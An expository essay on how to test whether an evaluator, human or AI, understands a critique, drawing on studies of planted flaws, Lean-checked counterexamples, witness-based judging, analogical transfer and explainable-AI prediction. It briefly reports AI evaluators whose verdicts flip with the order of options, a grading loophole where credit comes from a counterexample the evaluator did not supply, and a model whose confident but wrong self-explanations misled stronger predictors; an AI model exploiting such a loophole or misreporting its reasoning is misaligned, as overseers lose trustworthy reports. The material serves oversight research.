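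The main objection to logical analogy is that judging two arguments to have the same form already takes understanding. Govier accepts this, saying that people have to decide which of an argument's features matter and which are incidental before they copy its form. In *Can we have a Theory of Fallacies?* (2012), the philosopher Richard Davies takes the objection further. Every argument has the form "something, therefore something", including "Paris is in France, therefore Moscow is in Spain", which has a true premise and a false conclusion. If sharing a form with a bad argument were enough to refute an argument, this example would refute every argument.

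That is a serious problem for anyone who wants an analogy to prove that an argument is invalid, but much less of a problem for a tester. If people can't build a good parallel without seeing what the original argument depends on, a good parallel is evidence that they saw it. The difficulty is in the marking, because the marker has to judge whether the two arguments share the form that matters and has no program to run. The marijuana argument is especially awkward to mark because it only tries to make its conclusion likely. For arguments like that, the judgement depends more on content than on form, as the textbook chapter *Module 5* points out.

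Someone defending the original argument can also deny that the two arguments are alike. Podhoretz could have replied that marijuana, unlike water, introduces people to drug dealers. That may be true, but it is a new premise, so the parallel still shows that the one he stated wasn't enough. A marker should accept the parallel and could then ask the evaluator how they would answer this reply.

### Predicting what a flaw does to a result

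A flaw in a study often pushes the result in a particular direction, and an evaluator who understands the flaw should be able to say which. Suppose 1,000 people install an app, and 400 of them like it. A year later, 90% of those who liked it still use it, compared with 20% of the others. The company surveys its current users and reports that 75% (360 out of 480) like the app, compared with 40% of everyone who installed it.

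An evaluator who understands the flaw will predict that the survey makes the app look too good, and that contacting everyone who installed it would remove the effect. Someone who knows only the phrase "biased sample" might suggest surveying more of the current users, which would leave the result at about 75%. Asking only for the direction of the bias isn't enough, since a guess is right half the time. The tester can add a case where the bias runs the other way, such as a survey of people who rang the helpdesk to complain.

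The same questions work for the school that credited its new lunches for better exam results when it had also hired four more teachers. If the teachers caused the improvement, results should also rise in a similar school that hires teachers but keeps its old lunches. An evaluator who proposes that comparison understands what the critic's point implies.

But the direction isn't always predictable. If the school had also moved to a noisier building, the two changes could affect the results in opposite directions. An evaluator might understand both flaws and still not know which effect was larger. These tasks work best when the tester has planted a single flaw and knows its effect.

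### Tampered ML

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested AI evaluators on experiments from 981 published machine learning papers. They used language models to write up each experiment as a proposal and then make a copy with one planted flaw. The copies typically differed from the originals in only 2% of their text. The evaluator had to choose the sounder version of each pair twice, once in each order. It got credit only if it chose the original both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

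Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% on the 1,858 pairs. This probably overstates how well it would evaluate real proposals, which don't come with a sound copy for comparison. When the models rated each version separately on a sample of 1,000 pairs, Opus 5 rated the original higher in only 68.8% of them, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also marked some of the models' explanations using an unusually strict rubric. An explanation had to identify the element that had changed, the direction of the change and why it caused a problem. In one example from the project, the flawed design tunes a model's settings on the same test data later used to measure its accuracy, which makes the reported accuracy too high. An evaluator who objected that this made the accuracy too low would have named the right element but would get no credit.

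Of the 8,781 explanations they marked, 85.5% met all three requirements. Nearly all the others named the right element but gave the wrong direction or reason, and only eight reported no flaw. A marker who required only the right element would have passed 99.9%. The models could find the element easily because they could compare the two texts. An evaluator who has read a critique can find it just as easily, since the critic has usually named it.

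The marker was itself a model, Claude Opus 4.7, and it gave its own explanations the highest pass rate (92.6%). Two other models re-marked a sample of 160 explanations. If that sample was typical, the overall pass rate would have been about 79% with GPT-5.2 as the marker and 89% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but most explanations pass with any of the three markers.

This result is surprising because the researchers marked explanations only from cases in which a model had chosen correctly in one order and wrongly in the other. So the models usually gave the right reason for rejecting the flawed design, but preferred that design when the two versions were swapped. One model wrote that leaving failures out of a win rate "raises a red flag", but praised the same choice in the other order. Others noticed a flaw and excused it because it was openly disclosed. Even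 an explanation that passes a strict rubric can therefore come from an evaluator whose judgement depends on the order of the versions. A tester can easily check for this by asking again with the order swapped.

People had trouble agreeing on some of the flaws. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning examined 210 pairs and accepted 166 of the planted flaws as real and consequential. After adjusting for the many hard cases in that sample, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the whole set is valid. In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewers agreed that the method had changed but not that the change clearly made it worse. Some called the altered version a legitimate alternative. One failing input would settle such a disagreement about a program, but settling it here might require running both experiments.

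### Counterexamples that a computer can check

A computer can do some of the marking in mathematics. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned theorems into counterexample problems by deleting one condition from each. The original theorem states that *H*₁(*x*) and *H*₂(*x*) together imply *C*(*x*). Without *H*₁, a counterexample is any *x* for which *H*₂(*x*) is true and *C*(*x*) is false.

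With coins of 1, *c*₂ and *c*₃ in rising order, the coin program always uses the fewest coins if *c*₃ is a multiple of *c*₂. If that condition is deleted, the claim is false, and coins of 1, 3 and 4 are a counterexample. Any counterexample has to break the condition, or it would refute the original theorem too. But breaking the condition isn't enough, because the program is also right for every amount with coins of 1, 4 and 7.

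Li and colleagues used this in training. A model got most of the reward for proving that its counterexample worked, and a smaller part for proving that the deleted condition could fail. On 3,000 validation problems, this raised its first-attempt success rate from about 43% to 49%. A tester could likewise give partial credit to an evaluator who submits 1, 4 and 7. That evaluator has identified which condition matters but hasn't found a case where breaking it makes the conclusion false.

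The method produced about 575,000 problems from 322,000 theorems. Some have no counterexample, because the deleted condition was not necessary. To solve a problem, a model has to propose a counterexample and write a formal proof for Lean, a program that checks every step. The table gives the number of problems solved in two of the tests.

| Model | Textbook problems, 1 attempt | Textbook problems, 9 attempts | Proof steps, 1 attempt | Proof steps, 9 attempts |
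|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' model | 222 | 302 | 213 | 295 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-v2 | 127 | 224 | 144 | 234 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61 | 158 | 51 | 105 |

One set has 1,058 textbook problems. The other has 3,000 problems built from steps in a system's attempts to prove theorems, and refuting one of those steps takes a local counterexample in Lakatos's sense. Both sets contain mistakes, so the counts are better for comparing models than for estimating how often they succeed. The models are from 2025, and newer ones are far better at formal proof. DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model, did much worse than DeepSeek-Prover-v2, which specialises in formal proofs, so part of the difficulty was probably writing the proof. An evaluator could therefore find a correct counterexample and still fail.

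The checking could also produce false passes. Lean confirms that some counterexample exists, but the proof doesn't have to use the one the model proposed, and the smaller model that wrote the proofs often didn't use it. An evaluator could submit a useless case and get credit for a different one the prover found. The tester can prevent this by having Lean check that the evaluator's own case is a counterexample.

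Another problem is that Lean checks a formal translation of the claim, which may not match the original. Li and colleagues built a third test from faulty translations of correct theorems, where a counterexample refutes the translation but not the theorem.

### Checking someone else's counterexample

A critic can also supply the counterexample, so that the evaluator only has to check it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires every critique to include a *witness*, which is proof of an error that a judge can verify from a short excerpt of the work. It could be a counterexample to a lemma, a failing test or a mistake in one line of algebra. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole answer, because "it suffices to recognize, when shown, that something specific is wrong".

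In their experiment, eight language models wrote mathematics questions, answered one another's questions and criticised the answers. Other models judged the critiques, and people decided the cases where those judges disagreed. GPT-3.5 was by far the weakest model. Even with five attempts per topic, it produced a usable question with a correct answer in only 8 of 44 topics. Yet its rulings as a judge consistently agreed with those of the human judges.

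This is encouraging for AI oversight, where the evaluator is often weaker than the author, but nearly all of the critiques were correct. The automated judges ruled unanimously on 576 critiques of answers and upheld 566 of them, so a judge who accepted every critique would have matched them 98% of the time. Model rankings based on the weaker judges' rulings were almost identical to the original ones, but with so few incorrect critiques, accepting them all might have produced much the same ranking. A better test of the judges would include many more incorrect critiques.

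Successfully checking a witness shows that the evaluator can follow one case and see what it refutes, but not that they know why the case works or could find another. In *On Convincing Power of Counterexamples*, Buchbinder and Zazkis (2024) asked current and future mathematics teachers about the claim that *n*² + *n* + 17 is prime for every natural number *n*. The claim holds for every *n* up to 15, but 16 gives 289, which is 17 × 17. Anyone who can multiply can verify this without knowing that every multiple of 17 also fails, or that 20 fails for a different reason (437 is 19 × 23).

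The teachers accepted 16 as a counterexample, but many doubted the understanding of the student who offered it. One wanted to know whether the student could refute the claim "without just getting lucky by plugging in 16". The teachers were more impressed by a student who substituted 17*k* for *n* and factored the result. The article prints that student's answer as 17(17*k*² + 1), but it should be 17(17*k*² + *k* + 1). The number is still a multiple of 17, so the counterexample stands. One teacher praised the answer as "correct algebra". Unless the error is a misprint, that teacher accepted a sound conclusion without checking the step that led to it.

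Rejecting a good witness doesn't prove a lack of understanding either. Another student correctly described how to draw a four-sided figure that refuted a geometry claim, but only about a quarter of the teachers accepted the description. Many of the others wanted a drawing or a specific figure.

A tester can make checking more informative by mixing in false witnesses, such as *n* = 15, which gives the prime 257. The tester can also ask exactly what each witness refutes. Under Marro and colleagues' rules, judges reject a critic who calls a proof circular when the problem is a missing case, even though the proof is wrong. An evaluator who notices that the criticism doesn't match the flaw has done more than confirm a calculation.

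### Flaws that leave little but explanation

Some flaws cannot be shown with a single counterexample. Marro and colleagues mention claims that something exists. To refute such a claim, or a false critique of a correct program, the evaluator has to give a general reason.

A circular argument can't have a counterexample. "The program uses the fewest coins because no other payment uses fewer" assumes what it sets out to prove. The conclusion follows from the premise, so the step has no local counterexample, and no parallel argument of that form can have a true premise and a false conclusion. An evaluator could still pick out other circular arguments from a list, which is a transfer task. Otherwise, they have to explain the flaw.

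A proof may also leave out the reason for a true step. Marro and colleagues let critics object to this, with the gap itself as the witness. An evaluator can point to the gap just by repeating the critique, so to show any understanding it has to explain why the step isn't obvious or supply the missing reason.

Explanation matters most when the flaw is a matter of judgement. Suppose a council report recommends cameras in every park, and a critic objects that it gives too little weight to privacy. No case can prove the critic right, and two people who understand the objection may disagree about whether it is right. Even a transfer task would be hard to mark, because people would disagree about whether another report had the same flaw.

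For explanations like these, a marker could adapt the rubric from *Tampered ML*. The evaluator would have to identify the flawed part of the report, say which way it biases the recommendation and explain why. Someone who answers only "it ignores privacy" would fail. To prevent copying, the tester would again have to leave at least one of these points out of the critique.

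## Whether success carries over to new cases and better verdicts

An evaluator who has followed a critique of one proof should be able to find the same flaw in another. The well-known false proof that all horses are the same colour is a good test. It uses induction, which proves a claim for the smallest case and then shows that if the claim holds for one number, it holds for the next.

A single horse is the same colour as itself. Assume that the horses in any group of *n* share a colour, and take *n* + 1 horses. The first *n* share a colour, and so do the last *n*. The two groups have horses in common, so all *n* + 1 horses must be the same colour.

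A critic points out that the proof breaks at the step from one horse to two, because the two groups share no horse. With horses A and B, one group is just A and the other just B, so nothing connects their colours. The later steps are sound. With A, B and C, for example, one group is A and B and the other is B and C, so B connects them.

The same pattern "proves" that any set of points lies on one straight line. It starts from two points, which always lie on one line. With three points, A and B lie on a line, and so do B and C. These lines can be different because the groups share only B, and many lines pass through a single point. With four or more points, the groups share at least two points. Only one line passes through two given points, so both groups must lie on the same line. The proof therefore breaks only at the step from two points to three.

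An evaluator who has memorised "it breaks from one to two" will get this wrong, and so will one who remembers the critic's reason as "the groups have to overlap", because the groups of points do overlap. To get it right, the evaluator has to see that the overlap must be large enough to force both groups to have the same colour or lie on the same line.

| Claim | Starts from | The overlap must contain | Breaks at the step |
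|---|---|---|---|
| All horses are the same colour | 1 horse | 1 horse | from 1 to 2 |
| Any set of points lies on one line | 2 points | 2 points | from 2 to 3 |
| Any set of points, no three of them in line, lies on one circle | 3 points | 3 points | from 3 to 4 |
| If every two horses in a stable match, they all match | 2 horses | 1 horse | never |

The proof about the stable is sound, so it catches an evaluator who has learned to reject every argument of this shape.

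### Noticing that two problems are alike

People can fail a transfer task because they never notice that the new case resembles the old one. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Strong rays would also destroy healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would leave the tumour unharmed. One solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

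Some students had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will blow up a large force but not a small one, so he splits his army into small groups that arrive together along different roads.

In one experiment, 27 students studied this story and two unrelated ones, then wrote down what they remembered. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might help with the tumour problem, and 11 solved it. Only 3 of the 15 who got no hint solved it, and two of those three gave incomplete solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories. Yet the two groups had recalled similar amounts of the story about the general, averaging 32.1 and 33.5 of its 43 statements.

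Good recall therefore didn't mean that students would use the story unprompted. But most of the failures don't seem to have come from a lack of understanding, because the hint didn't name the story or give the solution. Later work supports this reading. Pedone et al. (2001) report that in the early experiments about 10% of people solved the problem with no story, 30% solved it after reading one, and roughly another 50% solved it after a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found that a hint helped.

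Failing a transfer task without a hint is thus very weak evidence against understanding. As a rough illustration, suppose that the 92% who succeeded with a hint understood the story and the rest did not. Then only about 22% of those who understand it (20 out of 92) will use it unprompted. In another of the experiments, 8% of students solved the problem without reading any story. If people who don't understand the story pass at that same rate, failing lowers the probability of understanding only from 50% to 46%.

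An evaluator gets a hint when asked whether the flaw in the coin program also occurs in the plan for hiring interpreters. The hint makes the question a fairer test of understanding, but the answer won't show whether the evaluator would have noticed the flaw in ordinary work. A tester can measure both understanding and noticing by first asking for any fault in the plan, then mentioning the coin program. Gick and Holyoak did something similar with 37 students who read only the story about the general. Before the hint, 43% had solved the problem, including two students who solved it before reading the story. After the hint, the total rose to 76%.

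A hint helps less when the new case is a poor match. In another version of the story, the general splits his army so that people all over the country can see a parade. The solution is the same, but there is no enemy to overcome. With a hint, 49% of the students who read this version solved the tumour problem, compared with 76% of those who read about the attack.

Students who worked out a solution themselves didn't always transfer it. When Gick and Holyoak described the general's problem without its solution, 22 of 45 students thought of splitting the army. Only 9 of those 22 then solved the tumour problem, even though they were told that the first problem might help. Some of the army-splitting solutions were incomplete, and most students had also suggested several other solutions, so the right one was easy to overlook. Still, an evaluator who constructs a failing input for one program may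 not recognise the same flaw in another.

People can also transfer an idea that doesn't work. Ten of the 24 students who suggested sending small groups down one road, one after another, then suggested spreading the rays over time, which would harm the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. Only 3 of the other 21 students suggested this. An evaluator could similarly make the mistake of reporting the coin program's flaw in a greedy method that works, which is another reason to include sound cases.

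Reading the story also narrowed students' search for other answers. Of those who had read about the attack, 2% suggested protecting the healthy tissue in some way, compared with 28% of those who hadn't. A critique might narrow evaluators' search in the same way, so that they apply its point correctly but miss an unrelated bug. Their verdicts would then be worse even though they had understood the critique.

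### Near and far transfer

A program with new coins differs less from the original coin program than a plan for hiring interpreters does, but more than the subject can change. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) lists nine dimensions of transfer. Three concern what a person learned, how the researchers measure the improvement, and how much the person has to remember. The other six concern the setting, and the examples here apply them to the coin program's flaw.

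| What changes | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A new set of coins | The plan for hiring interpreters |
| Place | The room where the evaluator read the critique | The evaluator's office |
| Time | A minute later | A month later |
| Purpose | Another test question | Reviewing code at work |
| Company | Alone, as before | In a meeting |
| Form | A written question | A colleague's spoken description |

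A new case can be close to the original on one dimension and far from it on another, so Barnett and Ceci reject a single figure for how well far transfer works. Subject seems to matter a lot. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that beginners in programming and statistics often use one example to solve another, but that unprompted transfer is much rarer between subjects that look different. An evaluator who finds the flaw with new coins a minute after reading the critique may well miss it in a scheduling program a month later.

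Pan and Rickard (2018), in *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning*, averaged the effect of taking a practice test across 192 results from 122 experiments with 10,382 people. In each experiment, some people practised recalling material and others saw it again without a test. When they later had to use the material in a new way, those who had practised did better by 0.40 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.50). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who practised did better than about 66% of the others.

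The benefit was relatively large for questions that required applying the material or drawing inferences from it, and for medical diagnosis. It was smallest for problems involving worked examples, for questions that swapped the cue and the answer, and for material that people had studied but not practised. After a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, there was often no benefit unless other conditions helped, such as a good score on the practice test or a later question with the same answer.

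These experiments tested whether practice tests improve transfer, not whether an evaluator's score predicts it. They do suggest that evaluators can learn from a check meant to measure their understanding. Asking where the coin program fails may therefore improve an evaluator's understanding of that flaw, though probably not of a second flaw that the questions leave out.

### Predicting what an AI system will do

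Evaluators have to give sound verdicts, so it matters whether those who pass a check judge better than those who fail it. Research on explanations of AI systems offers some indirect evidence. In these studies, an explanation takes the place of the critique, and researchers test whether it helps people predict the system's outputs.

*Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes two such tests. In forward simulation, a person predicts the system's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person changes the input to obtain a different output, which resembles a construction task. Some researchers also use the term "counterfactual simulation" when they change the input themselves and ask the person only to predict the output.

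Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used predictions in both their tests because asking people to invent changes was harder at scale. Their systems classified film reviews by whether they were positive, and people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers collected 2,166 responses from undergraduates, who predicted the systems' outputs before and after seeing one of five kinds of explanation. Right and wrong outputs were equally common, so students couldn't do well just by working out the right answer themselves.

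Most of the explanations made no clear difference to students' accuracy. One method, LIME, which estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to the output, raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points on the income data. Another method, which compared the input with a similar known example, raised accuracy by 9.53 points when students predicted the effect of a change to the input. These were the only two statistically significant gains among 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. There was no sign that students predicted better when they thought an explanation showed the system's reasons well.

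One of the reviews shows why a correct explanation may not help. The system judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and one explanation gave the presence of "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive verdict. The researchers then changed several words, including "bittersweet", and the verdict became negative. The explanation couldn't help predict the new verdict because it covered only reviews containing that word. A critique that identifies where a program fails, but not where it works, has the same limitation.

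A larger study tested heat maps that highlight the parts of an image an AI system relied on. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people to learn how a system classified images and then predict its output for new images shown without heat maps. One system told huskies from wolves partly by the background. After three training sessions, people who had seen the best type of heat map correctly predicted that system's output 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen none.

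The maps also helped with a system that classified leaves, but not with one that often confused two kinds of fox. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps showed which part of an image the system relied on, but not what it detected there. Knowing that a system relied on an animal's ears doesn't tell someone whether pointed or round ears made the difference. The critique "The bug is in line 12" is incomplete in the same way, because an evaluator who knows the line may still not know which inputs make it fail.

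*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested two kinds of explanation. One gives a single change that would alter an output, for example that a bank's AI system would approve a loan if the applicant earned £40,000. The other gives a range, such as £40,000 to £60,000. Ranges improved people's understanding compared with no explanation, but single values had no significant effect. A critic of the coin program could likewise say that with coins of 1, 3 and 4 it fails on 6, 10, 14 and so on, instead of naming only 6. Predictions with those coins would then be too easy to test understanding, so the tester would need to use different coins. *ALMANACS* (2023), a test of explanations, similarly uses unfamiliar cases because people or models can predict familiar ones by comparing them with known answers.

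Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested explanations that language models give of their own answers. People and AI judges saw a model's answer to a question such as "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and predicted its answer to a variation, such as one about a sports car. Both predicted more accurately when they also saw the model's explanation. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker AI judge and 15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve. The gains also depended on how the researchers varied the questions, so a tester's choice of cases can make the same explanation look more or less useful.

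Explanations don't always help, though. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), AI models predicted how another model's behaviour would change, this time for mistakes and unusual behaviour. The other model's ordinary explanations didn't help. After that model was trained, its explanations helped weak models predict better but made strong models predict worse, because it often made confident, specific claims that were wrong. A critic who correctly says that a program has a flaw but lists the wrong failing cases could mislead a capable evaluator in the same way.

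### Good predictions with the wrong explanation

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested both prediction and explanation. They showed 200 participants graphs that a simulated AI had classified, with highlighting on the part of each graph it had supposedly used. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more. The highlighting was 100% accurate for some participants and 85%, 70% or 55% accurate for others.

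Participants predicted the AI's decisions less well when the highlighting was 70% or 55% accurate than when it was fully accurate. Even with fully accurate highlighting, only some did much better than chance. When the researchers asked which pattern the AI had used, some participants who had predicted its decisions well described the wrong one.

Evaluators who predict an AI's decisions correctly but describe the wrong pattern may have used a shortcut that happened to work, or recognised the right pattern without being able to describe it. A tester could find out by showing them graphs on which the two patterns lead to different decisions. If their predictions follow the pattern they described, they had misunderstood the AI.

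Participants' own ratings were related to their prediction accuracy only when the highlighting was fully accurate. An evaluator's confidence may therefore be least useful when the critique contains mistakes, which is when a tester most needs to know whether the evaluator has understood the flaw.

### Predicting a decision and making one

Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, compared the two in online experiments. A simulated AI judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a given level, and was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained each decision either by showing four plates it classed as similar or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

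In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation and made their own decision. Everyone saw both kinds of explanation.

| | With similar plates | With ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
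| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction task showed no difference between the explanations, but in the decision experiment people were much better at catching the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates than when they saw a list of ingredients. Their preferences were misleading too. In the prediction experiment, 62% said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed similar plates, but in the decision experiment 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though it led them to accept more mistakes.

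Buçinca and colleagues think this happened because the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. When they asked 11 people to think aloud while making decisions, eight preferred the similar plates, as did most people in the prediction experiment. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them think harder, but such a small sample is weak evidence.

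Different people took part in the two main experiments, so the results can't show whether people who predict well also decide well. They do show that a prediction task can miss a large difference in how explanations affect decisions. Similarly, an evaluator might work carefully through a test about one critique, then accept the next without checking it.

Overall accuracy would also have hidden the problem. The AI was right three-quarters of the time, so the figures in the table work out to 74% correct decisions with similar plates and 73% with ingredients. The difference is clear only in the cases where the AI was wrong.

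### What the link to verdicts would take to measure

No study described here gave evaluators a critique, tested them with both a restatement and a task that uses the flaw, and then measured their verdicts. Baer and colleagues came closest to using both checks, but their participants didn't read a critique or give a verdict.

For AI evaluators, the results on single tasks aren't encouraging. In Deng and colleagues' study, running code helped one model break programs but barely improved its verdicts. Ebadian and colleagues' models could explain a flaw well but still judge inconsistently. These results don't rule out a link between success on such tasks and better verdicts, but a tester shouldn't assume one.

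There is also a limit to how much understanding can improve verdicts. In Elasky and colleagues' programming experiment, a judge who accepted every objection would have been wrong about only 15% to 33% of the programs concerned, so even perfect understanding couldn't improve its verdicts on them by more than that. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends estimating this kind of limit before running a study. It re-examines two earlier experiments. In one, explanations improved people's decisions about whether texts were deceptive. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and explanations offered little beyond what they could already work out, so a calculation beforehand would have predicted that explanations wouldn't help.

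Researchers could measure the link directly by giving evaluators a mix of true and false critiques, so that believing every critique no longer leads to good verdicts.

Each evaluator would restate the critique, predict what the program does on several inputs, then give a verdict. The researchers would compare how well the two checks, restatement and prediction, identified the evaluators who rejected false critiques. If 75% of those who passed a check rejected false critiques, compared with 60% of those who failed it, a study would need about 150 independent verdicts on such critiques from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

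The researchers would also need a randomly chosen group that gives verdicts without taking any check. If people who took the checks gave better verdicts on average than this group, the checks had made them think harder. A company could then use the checks to improve its evaluators' work, even if the scores didn't help it decide which evaluators to trust.
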